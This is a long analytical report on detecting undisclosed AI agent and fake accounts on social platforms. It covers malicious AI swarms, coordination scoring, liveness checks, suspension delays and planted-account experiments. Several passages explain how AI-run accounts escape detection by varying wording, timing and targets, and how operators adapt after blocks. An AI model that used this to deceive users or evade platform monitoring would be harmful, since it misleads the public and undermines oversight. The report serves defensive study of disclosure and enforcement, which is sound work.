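AI could make some of these comparisons less useful. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) describes a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content, and adapt to how people respond. The agents need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

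Schroeder and colleagues point out that existing methods generally catch coordinated accounts because their activity is too similar to be independent. Older bots copied and pasted the same text, often at the same time. A swarm of AI-run accounts can write a new text for every post, use the right slang for each community and post at irregular times. A program that looks for repeated phrases or synchronised posting could miss it.

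Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously monitor live traffic for patterns of coordination that would be improbable among independent people. This might catch agents that comparisons of phrases and links miss. Suppose that two agents in the worked example never repeat a phrase and have only one link in common, so that they score 0.05, like strangers. But each has replied to ten little-known local journalists, and nine of the ten are the same. Measured by the people they reply to, their score is 9/11, or 0.82. The operator can easily vary the wording, but the agents still have to serve the same purpose, which tends to show in whom they approach and what they promote. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest looking for accounts whose narratives shift together.

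An advantage of this approach is that platforms don't have to judge whether a post is true. A difficulty, which Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge, is that genuine movements also come in sudden bursts. After a controversial court ruling, thousands of people who have never met may contact the same few politicians within an hour. They also expect attackers to learn to imitate such movements, so they want defences to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover, but don't expect to prevent it entirely. They recommend testing detectors against simulated swarms, because defenders can't see how real ones make decisions.

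The article makes a policy argument and doesn't measure how many swarms such a detector would catch. Meta's success against networks that used AI is only limited evidence that the approach would work against a true swarm, because people seem to have run most of those networks.

### Investigation by people

A similarity score doesn't show why accounts are similar. If fifty accounts promote a petition, an investigator can check whether they belong to fifty tenants or to one office. Login records may settle this quickly, but outside researchers don't have them.

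Human judgement can be unreliable as well. Bellutta and Carley describe a study by Jones, who manually reviewed almost ten thousand tweets about Qatar, along with each account's picture and follower count, and found a high proportion of bots. They object that Jones didn't explain whether several people classified the accounts or how often they agreed. The same objection applies to most platform investigations, because companies rarely publish enough for anyone to repeat the work.

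Investigators can find fake accounts that few users would report. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* described an August 2026 investigation into 200,000 accounts, of which 200 had posted against AI data centres. Stan (2026) reported in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that most of the accounts X blamed for the data-centre posts had no engagement. Their links to a huge bot farm were probably much easier to notice than anything they posted.

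But investigation takes skilled people too long for a platform to use it on every account that might be missing a label.

### Challenging the owner

A platform that suspects an account is fake but lacks proof can ask its owner for evidence, and Facebook has long used photographs for this. According to TechRadar's *Facebook wants you to send a selfie*, the company looked for suspicious activity when people created accounts, sent friend requests or set up payments for advertisements.

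X introduced a liveness check in October 2026. If X's systems detect bot-like activity on an account, its owner must submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). X also planned to let people pass the check by waving a hand in front of the camera. The check is compulsory for flagged accounts, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their 'Liveness'* (2026).

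The term "liveness detection" comes from biometrics, where it means determining whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person who is physically at the sensor and not, for example, to a photograph, according to *Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026). A successful check therefore proves that somebody was there at the time, but not that this person writes the posts, reads them before they go out or will be there tomorrow. If X challenged "Laura Bennett", an employee of the campaign group could appear on camera without faking anything and let the agent carry on.

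Waving a hand can show that someone is present, but not that her name is Laura. Meta's video selfies come closer to establishing identity, because the company may compare them with photographs from the owner's profile, according to Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* That comparison could expose an account that uses a stranger's face, but not one with a landscape as its profile picture.

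Gervais (2026), in *What proof of human presence must mean*, argues that when an AI agent asks for approval, a biometric check should connect a person's presence to their deliberate approval of a specific action. This is practical for a bank transfer but would be very tiresome for an account that sends forty replies a day. However, approving each reply this way could help show that the account qualifies for the European exemption for messages that a person reviews and sends, which a monthly selfie couldn't do.

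A failed check doesn't prove that an account is fake either, because its owner may have no suitable camera, be in hospital or refuse to give biometric data to X. Schroeder and colleagues warn that biometric checks threaten privacy, that rules requiring real identities endanger dissidents, and that people can hijack accounts after verification. They suggest verifying people periodically while letting them post anonymously.

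Liveness checks are more useful for increasing the work needed to run many accounts. If each check takes one minute, an operator with 10,000 accounts needs about 167 hours of human labour to pass them all, compared with one minute for an operator with a single account.

### Suspension, and X's campaign against chatbots

Platforms have several penalties short of suspension. In July 2026, for instance, X began using its chatbot, Grok, to identify accounts that beg for engagement, and removed them from the programme that pays creators a share of revenue (Hutchinson, 2026, *X updates its engagement bait detection*). This penalty makes sense for people who post for money but would have little effect on a government.

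Later that month, Bier announced that X had found and removed 42,000 accounts that were "automating replies using chatbots". He said using AI to engage with people "without a human in the loop" went against X's mission, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026).

This is a closer precedent for AI disclosure rules than most political takedowns, because X objected to the automation itself. Bier's description comes close to the definition of an AI agent account. But X was enforcing a ban rather than a duty to disclose, and Bier didn't say how many of the accounts had labels or what evidence X used to identify them.

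Bier posted updates about the campaign for about a day, and Search Engine Journal collected them in *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*. He said most of the accounts had posted "thought-leadership slop" about AI to gain followers and attract paid promotions from technology companies. He estimated that 99.99% of spam on X has an economic motive.

That makes the campaign weaker evidence about political agents. People who sell promotion need large audiences, so they reply to popular posts in large numbers and within seconds. An agent trying to change the minds of a few hundred voters in one town does not need to be so conspicuous.

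The updates also show how quickly operators adapt. One spammer had changed his method 40 times in six months, each time after X had blocked the previous one. Some spammers had started to generate replies with X's Grok, a method Bier said X had blocked the day before. He said that X usually took 12 to 18 hours to respond, and that such problems had lasted for months at the old Twitter. One user reported that X had wrongly flagged his account as spam and restored it about 12 hours after he asked for a review.

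The number of removals doesn't show how many chatbots X missed. One user quoted by The News International thought there were "millions more left". This is only an impression, but X published nothing that would refute it.

X's own products complicate the campaign. In February, when Bier promised better bot detection and labels for AI content, X was also encouraging people to write posts with Grok, as Social Media Today pointed out. In August, a month after the removals, X launched an interface that lets companies build automated accounts to answer customers (Hutchinson, 2026, *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*). Banning unauthorised bots while selling authorised ones is consistent, but it means X can't treat AI authorship as proof of a violation and has to establish how an account works and whether it has permission.

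### Replacement accounts

Suspension removes an account but leaves its operator free to open another. Platforms therefore look for new accounts that resemble the old ones. In 2019, after Twitter suspended a set of accounts that it attributed to China, it found thousands more that had been created together. Bellutta and Carley cite the company's statement that it suspended these accounts before they were "substantially active". Twitter could act early partly because it already knew what the operation looked like.

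Faces, like devices and creation dates, can help platforms link accounts. Google says selfie videos help it verify that a user is a real person and hasn't violated its policies, which suggests that it checks for people it has penalised before. After two failed attempts, the user has to wait 30 days to try again.

These methods work best when an operator returns quickly and in large numbers. The trader-promoting spammer who changed his method 40 times was recognisable partly because he kept posting the same sort of message. A campaign that replaces one agent with another, under a new name and with a new subject, gives platforms much less to match. Researchers have separately measured how long such accounts last before suspension.

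### Which signals reveal an AI agent

Most of the evidence that platforms use to find fake accounts would not establish that an AI runs them.

| Signal | What it supports | Why it doesn't prove that an account is an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shared links, phrases or targets | Coordination | People with a common script produce the same pattern |
| Accounts created in a burst | Coordination, weakly | News events also bring in many new users |
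| Shared devices or logins | A common operator | The operator may type every post |
| Posts sent without any human tap | Automation | A simple script can do this |
| A chatbot's refusal message | AI authorship | A person may have pasted it |
| Failed liveness check | No person responded | The owner may be unable or unwilling |

The strongest evidence that an AI agent runs an account is a combination of signs of automation and signs of AI authorship. Suppose an account sends 400 replies a day, each within twenty seconds of the original post, and every reply answers a specific point. A person who spent two minutes on each reply would need more than 13 hours a day and would still be too slow. A simple script could reply that quickly but couldn't answer the points. An AI agent is by far the most likely explanation, and the platform can reach that conclusion without finding any related accounts.

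A platform can still find an agent by its coordination with other accounts. If the campaign group ran fifty agents, their overlapping targets might expose them, and the platform could suspend all fifty without proving that an AI controlled them. A regulator or prosecutor trying to enforce a disclosure rule would still lack that proof.

The hardest account to detect is a single AI agent that posts a few times a day. It has no related accounts, it posts at an ordinary pace, and its owner can pass a liveness check. The platform may still detect that the posts are sent automatically. If it doesn't, the best evidence could come from asking the owner or from the AI developer, whose records may show which customer's software generated the posts.

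## How long fake accounts last before suspension

A fake account's time to suspension runs from injection, when the account or its content enters a platform's conversation, to the day the platform disables it. In between, a person or software has to notice the account, and the platform has to decide that the account breaks a rule and then carry out that decision.

A fake account that posts little and belongs to no network may go unnoticed for years. If an account is part of a network, investigators may need weeks after the platform notices it to find the others. Even after deciding to suspend it, they may wait until they can remove the whole network at once, because suspending one account would warn the operator.

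A fake account can also enter a conversation long after it is registered. The dormant accounts that Meta traced to Pakistan had probably not yet entered any, so their age does not indicate how quickly Meta would catch an active account.

The EU's Digital Services Act provides a partial view of these delays because it requires platforms to submit a statement of reasons for their moderation decisions to a public database. *Automated Transparency* (2024) used these statements to measure both the time from posting to moderation and the time the platform then took to report its decision. For content posted after the database opened, reporting alone took 9.6 days on average, so treating the report date as the decision date would overstate the delay by more than a week. Neither measure shows when the platform first noticed the content, so the data can't distinguish slow detection from slow decision-making.

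The platforms also supply the dates themselves. In *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), X was the only platform that claimed to have applied every decision on the day the content appeared. TikTok, the next fastest, reported this for 89% of its decisions. X's figure probably reflects how it filled in the form more than how fast it worked.

### Dating a suspension from outside

Researchers who study individual accounts usually have even less information. X's programming interface shows that X has suspended an account, but not when. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of X displaying the country from which each account seemed to operate. X had suspended 125 of 4,100 accounts that claimed to be in the United States but apparently weren't, compared with 14 of 4,100 whose claim was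 accurate. Without suspension dates, the researchers couldn't establish whether the display had made suspension more likely.

When the date of an account's suspension is unknown, the usual substitute is the date of its last visible post. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (2018) used this method for spam accounts that advertised phone numbers on several social networks. The researchers looked the accounts up six months after collecting their posts and assumed that each missing account had lost access right after its last post. On that assumption, the accounts had been active for 33 days on average.

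The date of an account's last post may be better than its suspension date for measuring influence, because an account that has stopped posting reaches few new people. But it can't show whether the platform stopped the account or the operator abandoned it. Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2022), in *Characterizing Retweet Bots*, found signs of both in accounts whose retweets another researcher had bought. One group consisted largely of hijacked accounts. The number of active accounts in this group fell from 379 on 25 August 2017 to 17 the next day, although Twitter hadn't suspended them. The researchers suspect a "softban", such as a demand for phone verification. A second group became inactive that autumn. Twitter suspended those accounts, but it is unclear whether the suspensions caused the inactivity or came later. The two groups had stayed active for between six months and two and a half years.

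Samples of suspended accounts, like takedown reports, leave out the accounts the platform never caught. Suppose an operator opens 100 accounts. The platform suspends 40 of them after two days and 10 after 100 days, but never finds the other 50. The median time to suspension among the suspended accounts is two days, even though half of the operator's accounts are still posting. Researchers who don't plant their own accounts can still avoid this error by choosing which accounts to track before they know what will happen to them.

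### New accounts that vanish within days

Some of the shortest recorded lifespans belong to accounts created around major events. For *How does Twitter account moderation work?*, Pierri, Luceri and colleagues (2022) collected 270 million tweets by 16 million users about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and that spring's French presidential election. On 23 May 2022 they asked Twitter which of the accounts it had suspended. Researchers in earlier studies had often waited years to check. The results are dated because they describe Twitter before Elon Musk bought it and before operators could cheaply run accounts on language models.

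| | Invasion of Ukraine | French election |
|---|---|---|
| Period of collection | 22 February to 28 April | 3 April to 15 May |
| Users | 15.0 million | 2.8 million |
| Accounts suspended by 23 May | 288,723 | 24,805 |
| Accounts created during collection | 863,017 | 80,623 |
| Share of those new accounts suspended | 14% | 8.8% |
| Median lifespan of suspended new accounts | 1 day | 1 day |

Accounts that already existed when the data collection began lasted longer than new ones, regardless of how much they tweeted. Pierri and colleagues suggest that Twitter treated a recent creation date as a warning sign.

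The one-day median excludes the large majority of new accounts, which Twitter had not suspended by 23 May. Most of them presumably belonged to ordinary people, but Pierri and colleagues warn that some active accounts may behave just as badly as suspended ones. The French collection also ran for six weeks, so no new account in it could show a longer lifespan.

Accounts that tweeted a lot lasted longer than quiet ones. This must be partly because accounts that were suspended early had less time to tweet, so the pattern doesn't necessarily mean that Twitter tolerated the more active accounts.

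In the French data, suspensions peaked around the two rounds of voting, on 10 and 24 April, and suspensions of new accounts peaked a few days before the second round. Pierri and colleagues infer that Twitter was more alert near voting days. That is plausible, especially since the accounts Twitter later suspended were also created in peaks a few days before each round. But the researchers dated each suspension by the account's last appearance in tweets about the election, and this method could produce a similar peak by itself. People talk about an election most around the vote, so many accounts will make their last appearance then, regardless of when Twitter suspends them.

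*Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures from an archive of posts that X had classified as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026. The researchers found 734,173 accounts that wrote mostly in Chinese and largely repeated wording other accounts were also posting. The median time from an account's first post to its last was about 1.8 days. X had suspended 96.79% of these accounts by the time the researchers checked, compared with 22% in a sample of other Chinese-language accounts.

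This is good evidence that X still removes crude spam in huge quantities, but poor evidence about political AI agents. Political claims made up only 0.038% of the posts, and the researchers acknowledge that their method would miss accounts that vary their wording. The measured lifespans may also be too short, because an account could have kept posting outside the part of X that the archive covers. The operators, who often registered accounts seconds apart, may have planned to discard them after a day or two anyway.

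Chowdhury, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Factors Associated with Twitter Account Suspension Following the 2020 U.S. Presidential Election*, collected election tweets from about 21 million users and began checking the accounts on 1 January 2021. Twitter had suspended 355,573 of them. The suspended accounts were 964 days old on average, while a comparison group of unsuspended accounts averaged 1,973 days. An account's age can overstate how long it escaped detection, because its owner may have behaved well until the election, or an operator may have bought it a week earlier.

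### Accounts that last for months or years

For *Information Operations in Turkey*, Merhi, Rajtmajer and Lee (2021) picked out suspect accounts and then waited to see whether Twitter would suspend them. They began by finding 13 live accounts that closely resembled the 7,340 Twitter had already taken down and linked to Turkey's ruling party, the AKP. They then collected the 13 accounts' followers and the accounts the 13 followed. After removing President Erdoğan, the accounts he followed and any account created before 2020, they had 7,973 suspect accounts in December 2020.

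By February 2021 Twitter had suspended 1,105 of the suspects, or 14%. By 6 December 2021 it had suspended 2,454, or 31%, so more than two-thirds had gone a year without suspension.

Some of the suspects may have been genuine AKP supporters. Merhi and colleagues trained a language model to distinguish accounts in the takedown from those of ordinary Turkish users, and ran it on the suspects that had tweeted. Twitter had suspended 1,648 (28%) of the 5,829 accounts that the model flagged as state-linked, which is about the same rate as for the suspects overall. The model made mistakes, so this doesn't settle how many of the surviving accounts were fake, but it suggests that genuine supporters aren't the main reason so many suspects survived.

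Suspensions slowed over the year, perhaps because Twitter caught the most conspicuous accounts first. At the pace of the first two months, it would have suspended about 59% of the accounts by December.

The date of a takedown announcement is a poor guide to when the accounts became inactive. Twitter announced the original takedown on 11 June 2020, but 1,422 of the accounts had last tweeted in January. Merhi and colleagues date the suspension of another 2,143 accounts to 2019 and 1,239 to 2018. They couldn't tell whether Twitter had suspended the January group all at once or whether the operators had already begun moving to new accounts.

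Accounts that were almost certainly automated also targeted Turkey. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) describes accounts that all posted the same slogan, surrounded by random words, within about a minute and then deleted their tweets. Twitter ignored deletions when compiling its trending list, so the slogan could trend after the tweets were gone.

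In February 2023, Elmas checked 195,116 bots that had taken part in such attacks since 2015. Twitter had suspended 22% of them, another 19% no longer existed for unclear reasons, and 59% were still on the platform. Bots that Elmas had seen attack more than twenty times were no more likely to be gone than those seen once. Twitter seems to have removed the bots in batches, without giving priority to the most active. Some batches stopped attacking even though their accounts remained.

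The purges could come too late to protect a vote. Turkey held a general election in June 2018, and 85% of the bots that stopped attacking that month had started before June. Twitter was quicker in February 2019, when 62% of the bots that stopped had started in January or February.

Botometer is a public service that estimates how likely an account is to be a bot. In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026) studied logs of more than a million checks by the public between September 2020 and June 2023. Using a 1% sample of tweets, the study compared accounts that someone had just checked with accounts that nobody would check for at least another four months. After 30 days, the checked accounts were slightly less likely than the others to have disappeared from the sample. After 120 days, 14.5% of them had disappeared, compared with 11.2% of the others. Elmas suggests that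 this pattern may reflect a lag in enforcement.

In August 2026, Elmas looked up 5,000 of the checked accounts on X. The platform had suspended 11.0% of those that had disappeared from the sample and 13.3% of those that hadn't, so most disappearances must have had causes other than suspension, such as owners losing interest.

Elmas also looked up all 801 accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day. More than three years after the logs ended, X had suspended 22.3% of them, compared with an estimated 12.9% of all checked accounts. Widespread suspicion was therefore informative, but the accounts X had not suspended can't all be counted as enforcement failures, because people also suspected genuine accounts, including Elon Musk's, which was checked most often.

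The accounts people checked had a median age of almost four years, and only 4.4% were 30 days old or younger. The public can't be relied on to notice a fake account in its first few days, when many people may already have read its posts.

Some operations have lasted for years. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) describes a set of covert campaigns that promoted pro-Western views in the Middle East and Central Asia for almost five years. Twitter and Meta removed the accounts in July and August 2022. The Facebook and Instagram accounts had been active between 2017 and July 2022, according to The Record's *Meta, Twitter took down accounts engaging in pro-U.S. covert influence campaigns*. Twitter's data went back to 2012 but included accounts from an older American operation that researchers already knew about.

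The operation was five years old, but many of its accounts were newer. Those aimed at Central Asia were created between June 2020 and March 2022, so they lasted from a few months to about two years. The operation may have survived partly because few users noticed it, which left few to report it. Its average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets.

### What accounts post before removal

Delay matters because fake accounts can keep posting until they are suspended. *The Instigators and Targets of Organised Social Media Manipulation* (Bailey and Howard, 2022) covers 89,104 accounts that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021 for taking part in influence operations. The accounts had posted more than 257 million tweets, which drew more than 754 million engagements. That is about 2,900 tweets per account and three engagements per tweet.

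These totals probably include some genuine tweets. The Turkish takedown, for example, contained hijacked accounts, whose original owners would have written the earlier posts. The totals also leave out operations that Twitter missed. Only 6% of the tweets were in English, compared with 27% in Turkish and 30% in Arabic, but Bailey and Howard caution that Twitter may have searched harder in some languages than in others.

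Short-lived accounts can post a great deal. The Chinese-language accounts that Ichikawa and colleagues studied posted an average of about 675 times each, despite a median lifespan of less than two days. However, most of the reactions to their most popular posts came from other accounts in the same group. The pro-Western operation posted far less, yet at least 60,000 active Twitter accounts engaged with it, according to SC Magazine. The number of posts is therefore a poor measure of how many people an operation reached.

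### From delay to reach

A simple calculation shows how much faster suspension could achieve. Suppose that an account reaches the same number of people every day of a campaign that lasts *H* days. Suppose also that the platform is equally likely to suspend it on any day, so that the delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *L* days. The chance that the account is still active after *t* days is e^(−*t*/*L*). Adding up these chances over the whole campaign gives the expected number of active days, *L*(1 − e^(−*H*/*L*)). Dividing by *H* gives the share of its possible reach that the account delivers:

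(*L*/*H*)(1 − e^(−*H*/*L*))

If a fake account opens on the first day of a 60-day election campaign and has the same chance of suspension each day, an average delay of 30 days before suspension leaves it active for an expected 43% of the campaign. If the platform cuts the average delay to seven days, the share falls to 12%.

Platforms don't suspend accounts at a constant rate. The new accounts in Pierri's data were often suspended immediately, while suspensions of the Turkish suspects slowed with time. If half of an operator's accounts last one day on average and the other half last 59, the overall average is still 30 days, but the accounts now deliver 32% of their possible reach, and 97% of that comes from the longer-lived half. A platform that reports how quickly it removes most fake accounts may therefore be describing the ones that contribute least to reach.

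The calculation also assumes that the operator gives up after a suspension. If a replacement account appears after *d* days and the cycle repeats, the operator is present for *L*/(*L* + *d*) of the time. With an average delay of seven days before suspension and a replacement the next day, the operator is present 87.5% of the time.

| Average days to suspension | Share of 60-day reach without replacement | Time present with a replacement after one day |
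|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 7 | 12% | 87.5% |
| 30 | 43% | 97% |
| 90 | 73% | 99% |

Cutting the average delay before suspension from 30 days to seven would remove nearly three-quarters of the reach of an operator who never returns. An operator who returns the next day would lose only a tenth of their time on the platform.

The Turkish cases suggest that replacement can be quick. Merhi and colleagues identified 169 of the live accounts as probable replacements for accounts in the takedown, mainly from similarities in their names and profiles. Other accounts named their backups in their profiles. Because a backup is already active when the main account is suspended, *d* can be close to zero.

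The operators behind the trend bots seem to have stockpiled accounts or bought them from someone who had. Among the bots that still existed in 2023, 65% first attacked more than a year after they were created. Twitter's largest purge, in October and November 2021, stopped more than 10,000 bots. Elmas estimates that fake trends had made up 30% of Turkey's daily top five earlier that year. Their share fell to 10% by March 2022 but rose back to 20% by November.

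An operator can have an active account but no audience, because a replacement account takes time to attract readers. If it takes five days to attract any, an operator whose accounts last seven days on average has an audience only 43% of the time, compared with 82% for accounts that last 30 days. Fast suspension therefore hurts an operator who depends on followers much more than the table suggests. It does less harm to one whose agents reply under popular posts, because they don't need followers.

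### The delay that matters for disclosure

A disclosure rule is meant to tell people that they are dealing with an AI while the interaction is happening. Suspending an unlabelled agent after a week protects only the people it hasn't yet contacted. If "Laura Bennett" sends forty replies a day and lasts seven days, the agent will have sent 280 replies to people who didn't know an AI was answering them.

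Even an account suspended within a few hours may already have reached most of its readers. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) found in *The Half-Life of a Tweet* that a tweet's views per second peaked 72 seconds after posting on average. The typical tweet received half of its views within about 80 minutes, and after a day about 95% of tweets were getting hardly any. These measurements are from early 2023, and X has changed since then. If they are still roughly right, most readers would see a post before X acted, since its head of product said it usually takes 12 to 18 hours to respond to new spam methods. The European Commission expects notice before the first interaction, so any delay would breach that standard.

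A better measure of a disclosure rule would be the share of an agent's interactions that take place without a label. This depends on how many operators comply and how quickly platforms find the rest. Suppose 100 agents each send 40 replies a day during a 60-day campaign. Half of them carry labels, and the platform suspends the others after 30 days on average, with operators not replacing them. About a third of the replies would be unlabelled. Cutting the delay to seven days would reduce this to about 10%. Keeping the delay at 30 days but persuading 90 of the 100 operators to use labels would reduce it to about 5%.

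A platform can also make the disclosure itself, without waiting for operators to comply or for investigators to find them. X did this for location in November 2025, when it began showing each account's apparent country or region on its profile page. Chuai and colleagues followed accounts that claimed to be in the United States for 14 weeks afterwards. Accounts whose claim was contradicted by X's label reduced their posting by 13.1% relative to accounts whose claim was accurate. The reduction was concentrated among accounts in Africa and Asia. Some of the contradicted accounts may have belonged to Americans who had moved abroad.

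However, readers engaged with each post about as much as before, perhaps because the location appears only on the profile page. An AI label there could also go unnoticed.

X can infer an account's country from its internet connection, but AI use is harder to infer. The nearest equivalent would be to label every post made through X's official API as automated before anyone reads it, although this would miss agents that post by other routes.

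## Tests in which researchers planted or bought fake accounts

Researchers who open a fake account themselves know that it is fake and when it began posting. They can therefore measure directly how long the platform takes to suspend it, and count a miss if it never does. Researchers who study other operators' accounts usually have to guess both facts.

X had left active 22,394 of the Chinese-language accounts that Ichikawa and colleagues classified as spam. The researchers couldn't tell from the data whether X had missed these accounts or they had misjudged them. Because of this, and because X doesn't publish its reasons for suspending accounts, they treat suspensions as corroboration and not as a measure of their method's accuracy. AI-run accounts are even harder to study from outside. According to *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), there is no public, manually labelled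 dataset of accounts confirmed to run on language models, so the study had to simulate them without using a language model.

Planted accounts have limits too. Researchers can't ethically spread lies or abuse, so their accounts tend to be harmless, and most teams plant only a few. Researchers can also pay a company for likes and comments and note which accounts deliver them. Those accounts are almost certainly inauthentic, and the researchers know when the fake activity began, but not how old the accounts are.

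### The NATO StratCom experiment

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research and training centre in Riga, has bought fake engagement for tests since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the sixth round, which ran from September to November 2025 on seven platforms. The researchers registered four accounts on each platform, 28 in total, and published 126 posts. They then ordered engagement from ten companies. They received about 99,000 likes, comments, shares and views, and identified 30,011 accounts that had supplied them.

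The report says this cost €252. It gives the same figure for a separate test with advertisements, so the two tests may have cost about €500 together. Either way, each fake account cost less than two cents.

Five weeks after the purchase, the researchers checked which accounts still existed. They had counted the surviving engagement a week earlier.

| Platform | Fake accounts gone after five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks | Engagement left in the 2024 test |
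|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% | 99% |
| X | 82% | 43% | 62% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% | 79% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% | Not tested |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% | 93% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% | 99% |
| TikTok | 4% | 83% or 68% | Almost 100% |

On average, 50.4% of a platform's fake accounts had gone, compared with 13% in 2024. This average counts all seven platforms equally, so the share of all 30,011 accounts that had gone may be different. The report's summary says that X removed about half of its fake accounts, but the main text says 82%, and the average is correct only with the 82% figure.

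The improvement since 2024 is real but probably smaller than it looks. VKontakte, a Russian network, removed 96% of the accounts, up from 2%, and that change alone makes up more than two-fifths of the rise on the six platforms in both tests. The researchers also waited five weeks this time instead of four, and they bought about four times as much engagement, which may have made the accounts easier to notice. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024) had suggested that most platforms missed the previous test because it was so small. The 2024 removal rate in that report is 15%, not 13%.

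Removing a fake account doesn't always remove its engagement. On Bluesky more than half of the accounts disappeared, but all of the fake engagement remained. VKontakte also left the likes and comments of deleted accounts in place. TikTok, by contrast, removed a larger share of the engagement than of the accounts behind it. The report gives two figures for the engagement left on TikTok, 83.13% in the text and 68.13% in a table. The text groups TikTok with Instagram as one of the weaker platforms, which fits the higher figure better.

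Platforms can also block fake activity before it appears. In the advertising test, the researchers bought comments on their own advertisements. After three days, none had appeared on TikTok, and fewer than 1% of those ordered had appeared on Facebook. Instagram showed more than three times as many as the researchers had bought. TikTok was the best of the five platforms in this test at stopping fake accounts from commenting, although it was the worst of the seven platforms at removing them.

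### Reporting the accounts that were left

After the five weeks, the researchers reported a sample of the surviving accounts to the platforms, as an ordinary user might. Facebook removed the largest share within five days, nearly a quarter, followed by Bluesky. X removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%.

The reported accounts had already survived five weeks of detection, so they were presumably harder to identify than the ones already removed. This matters most on X and VKontakte, where few accounts were left to report. Out of every 100 fake accounts, X removed 82 before the reports and less than one more afterwards. Facebook removed 39 before the reports and would have removed about 15 more if the researchers had reported all the survivors, which is still fewer overall than X.

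The report doesn't compare the reported accounts with unreported ones, but the earlier removals allow a rough estimate of how many reported accounts would have disappeared anyway. If a share *r* of the accounts disappears in 35 days at a steady rate, a share 1 − (1 − *r*)^(5/35) of the remaining accounts should disappear in the next five days.

| Platform | Expected to go in five days at a steady rate | Went within five days of a report |
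|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 37% | 2% |
| X | 22% | 2.5% |
| Facebook | 7% | Nearly 25% |

Facebook removed over three times as many accounts as it would have at its earlier pace, so user reports probably helped there. On X and VKontakte, removals almost stopped. Those two platforms seem to have quickly removed the accounts they could recognise and then done little about the rest, even when users reported them.

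The reported accounts might also have disappeared later. In 2024 Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk rechecked accounts that the centre had reported in its 2022 study. Only 11.3% were still active on X, compared with 54–67% on VKontakte, Facebook and Instagram, and 82–95% on YouTube and TikTok.

These results are discouraging for a disclosure rule that relies on user reports. The researchers knew that the accounts they reported were fake, whereas a user may only suspect that "Laura Bennett" is an AI agent, and there is much less visible evidence against that account than against one that sells likes.

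### The accounts the researchers ran themselves

The 28 accounts that published the posts are a smaller but closer test because the researchers had planted them. Two months after the experiment began, Bluesky had removed all four of its accounts and X had removed two of its four, both citing inauthentic behaviour. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mention no such removals on the other five platforms.

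The two accounts that X removed had taken part in fake follower activity, which would have given X a reason to suspect them whatever they posted. X wouldn't have that reason to suspect an AI agent that never buys followers.

Some of the posts came from an AI persona. Once the researchers had set it up, software generated its text, pictures and videos and published them without human intervention. This worked on every platform in the test. The persona didn't hold conversations, so the test doesn't show how platforms would treat an AI agent that argues with strangers.

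When the researchers tried to open accounts automatically, Facebook and Bluesky suspended the new accounts at once, but the attempt succeeded on TikTok, YouTube, X and Instagram. Automated registration matters to an operator who wants thousands of accounts, but the owner of one agent can open the account by hand.

### What the platforms disclosed, and what the test left out

The researchers contacted the platforms at the end of the experiment, and only TikTok replied. It said it combines machine learning with dedicated teams and monitors the market in fake accounts. When the researchers then gave TikTok a sample of the posts with bought engagement, it removed the fake activity from those posts but left it on the posts they hadn't mentioned. TikTok evidently could recognise the fake activity, or at least took the researchers' word for it, but it wasn't finding fake activity on its own.

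TikTok, which removed the fewest test accounts, published the most detailed reports on its enforcement, including on covert influence operations. X, which removed 82%, had published nothing since a report covering 2024. Meta gave figures for fake accounts on Facebook but not on Instagram, while YouTube and Bluesky published partial annual totals. A regulator who judged the platforms by their own reports could therefore easily rank them in the wrong order.

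The researchers bought engagement only for nonpolitical posts. A platform that watches political conversations more closely, especially before an election, might have handled fake engagement on political posts better. But some of the fake accounts were politically active. On X, some also reposted criticism of the EU's Digital Services Act, and on Facebook, hundreds followed pages that presented themselves as Chinese news sources. Instagram was the only platform where the researchers found no political activity by the accounts they had hired.

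The kind of account the researchers could buy is a more serious limit on what these tests show about AI agents. Engagement sellers use the same accounts for many customers, so the accounts like and follow things that have nothing in common except that somebody paid. In an analysis for the same report, the detection company Cyabra describes newer fake accounts that use AI to write relevant comments under posts by journalists and influencers and have less contact with other fake accounts. Cyabra judged that 22% of 3,622 profiles discussing Russian drones over Poland in September 2025 were inauthentic. That figure can't be checked independently because nobody planted those accounts.

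"Laura Bennett" would behave much more like the accounts Cyabra describes than like the ones for sale, so the share of such agents that X would catch is probably far below its 82%.

### One test post on eight platforms

An older test came closer to the case of a lone agent. In *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, led from the University of Notre Dame, gave an AI model control of one account on each of eight platforms. They opened the accounts by hand, and software then logged in and published one harmless item made with AI, usually just the word "test". They checked regularly for any response until 31 July 2024.

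| Platform | What happened |
|---|---|
| X | No action, although the software didn't use the official interface as X requires |
| LinkedIn | No action, although LinkedIn bans bots |
| Mastodon | No action, although the account had no bot label |
| TikTok | No action on a realistic AI video without a label |
| Reddit | No action, but the bot posted in the researchers' own private community and broke no rule |
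| Facebook | Three accounts suspended as fake; the fourth remained |
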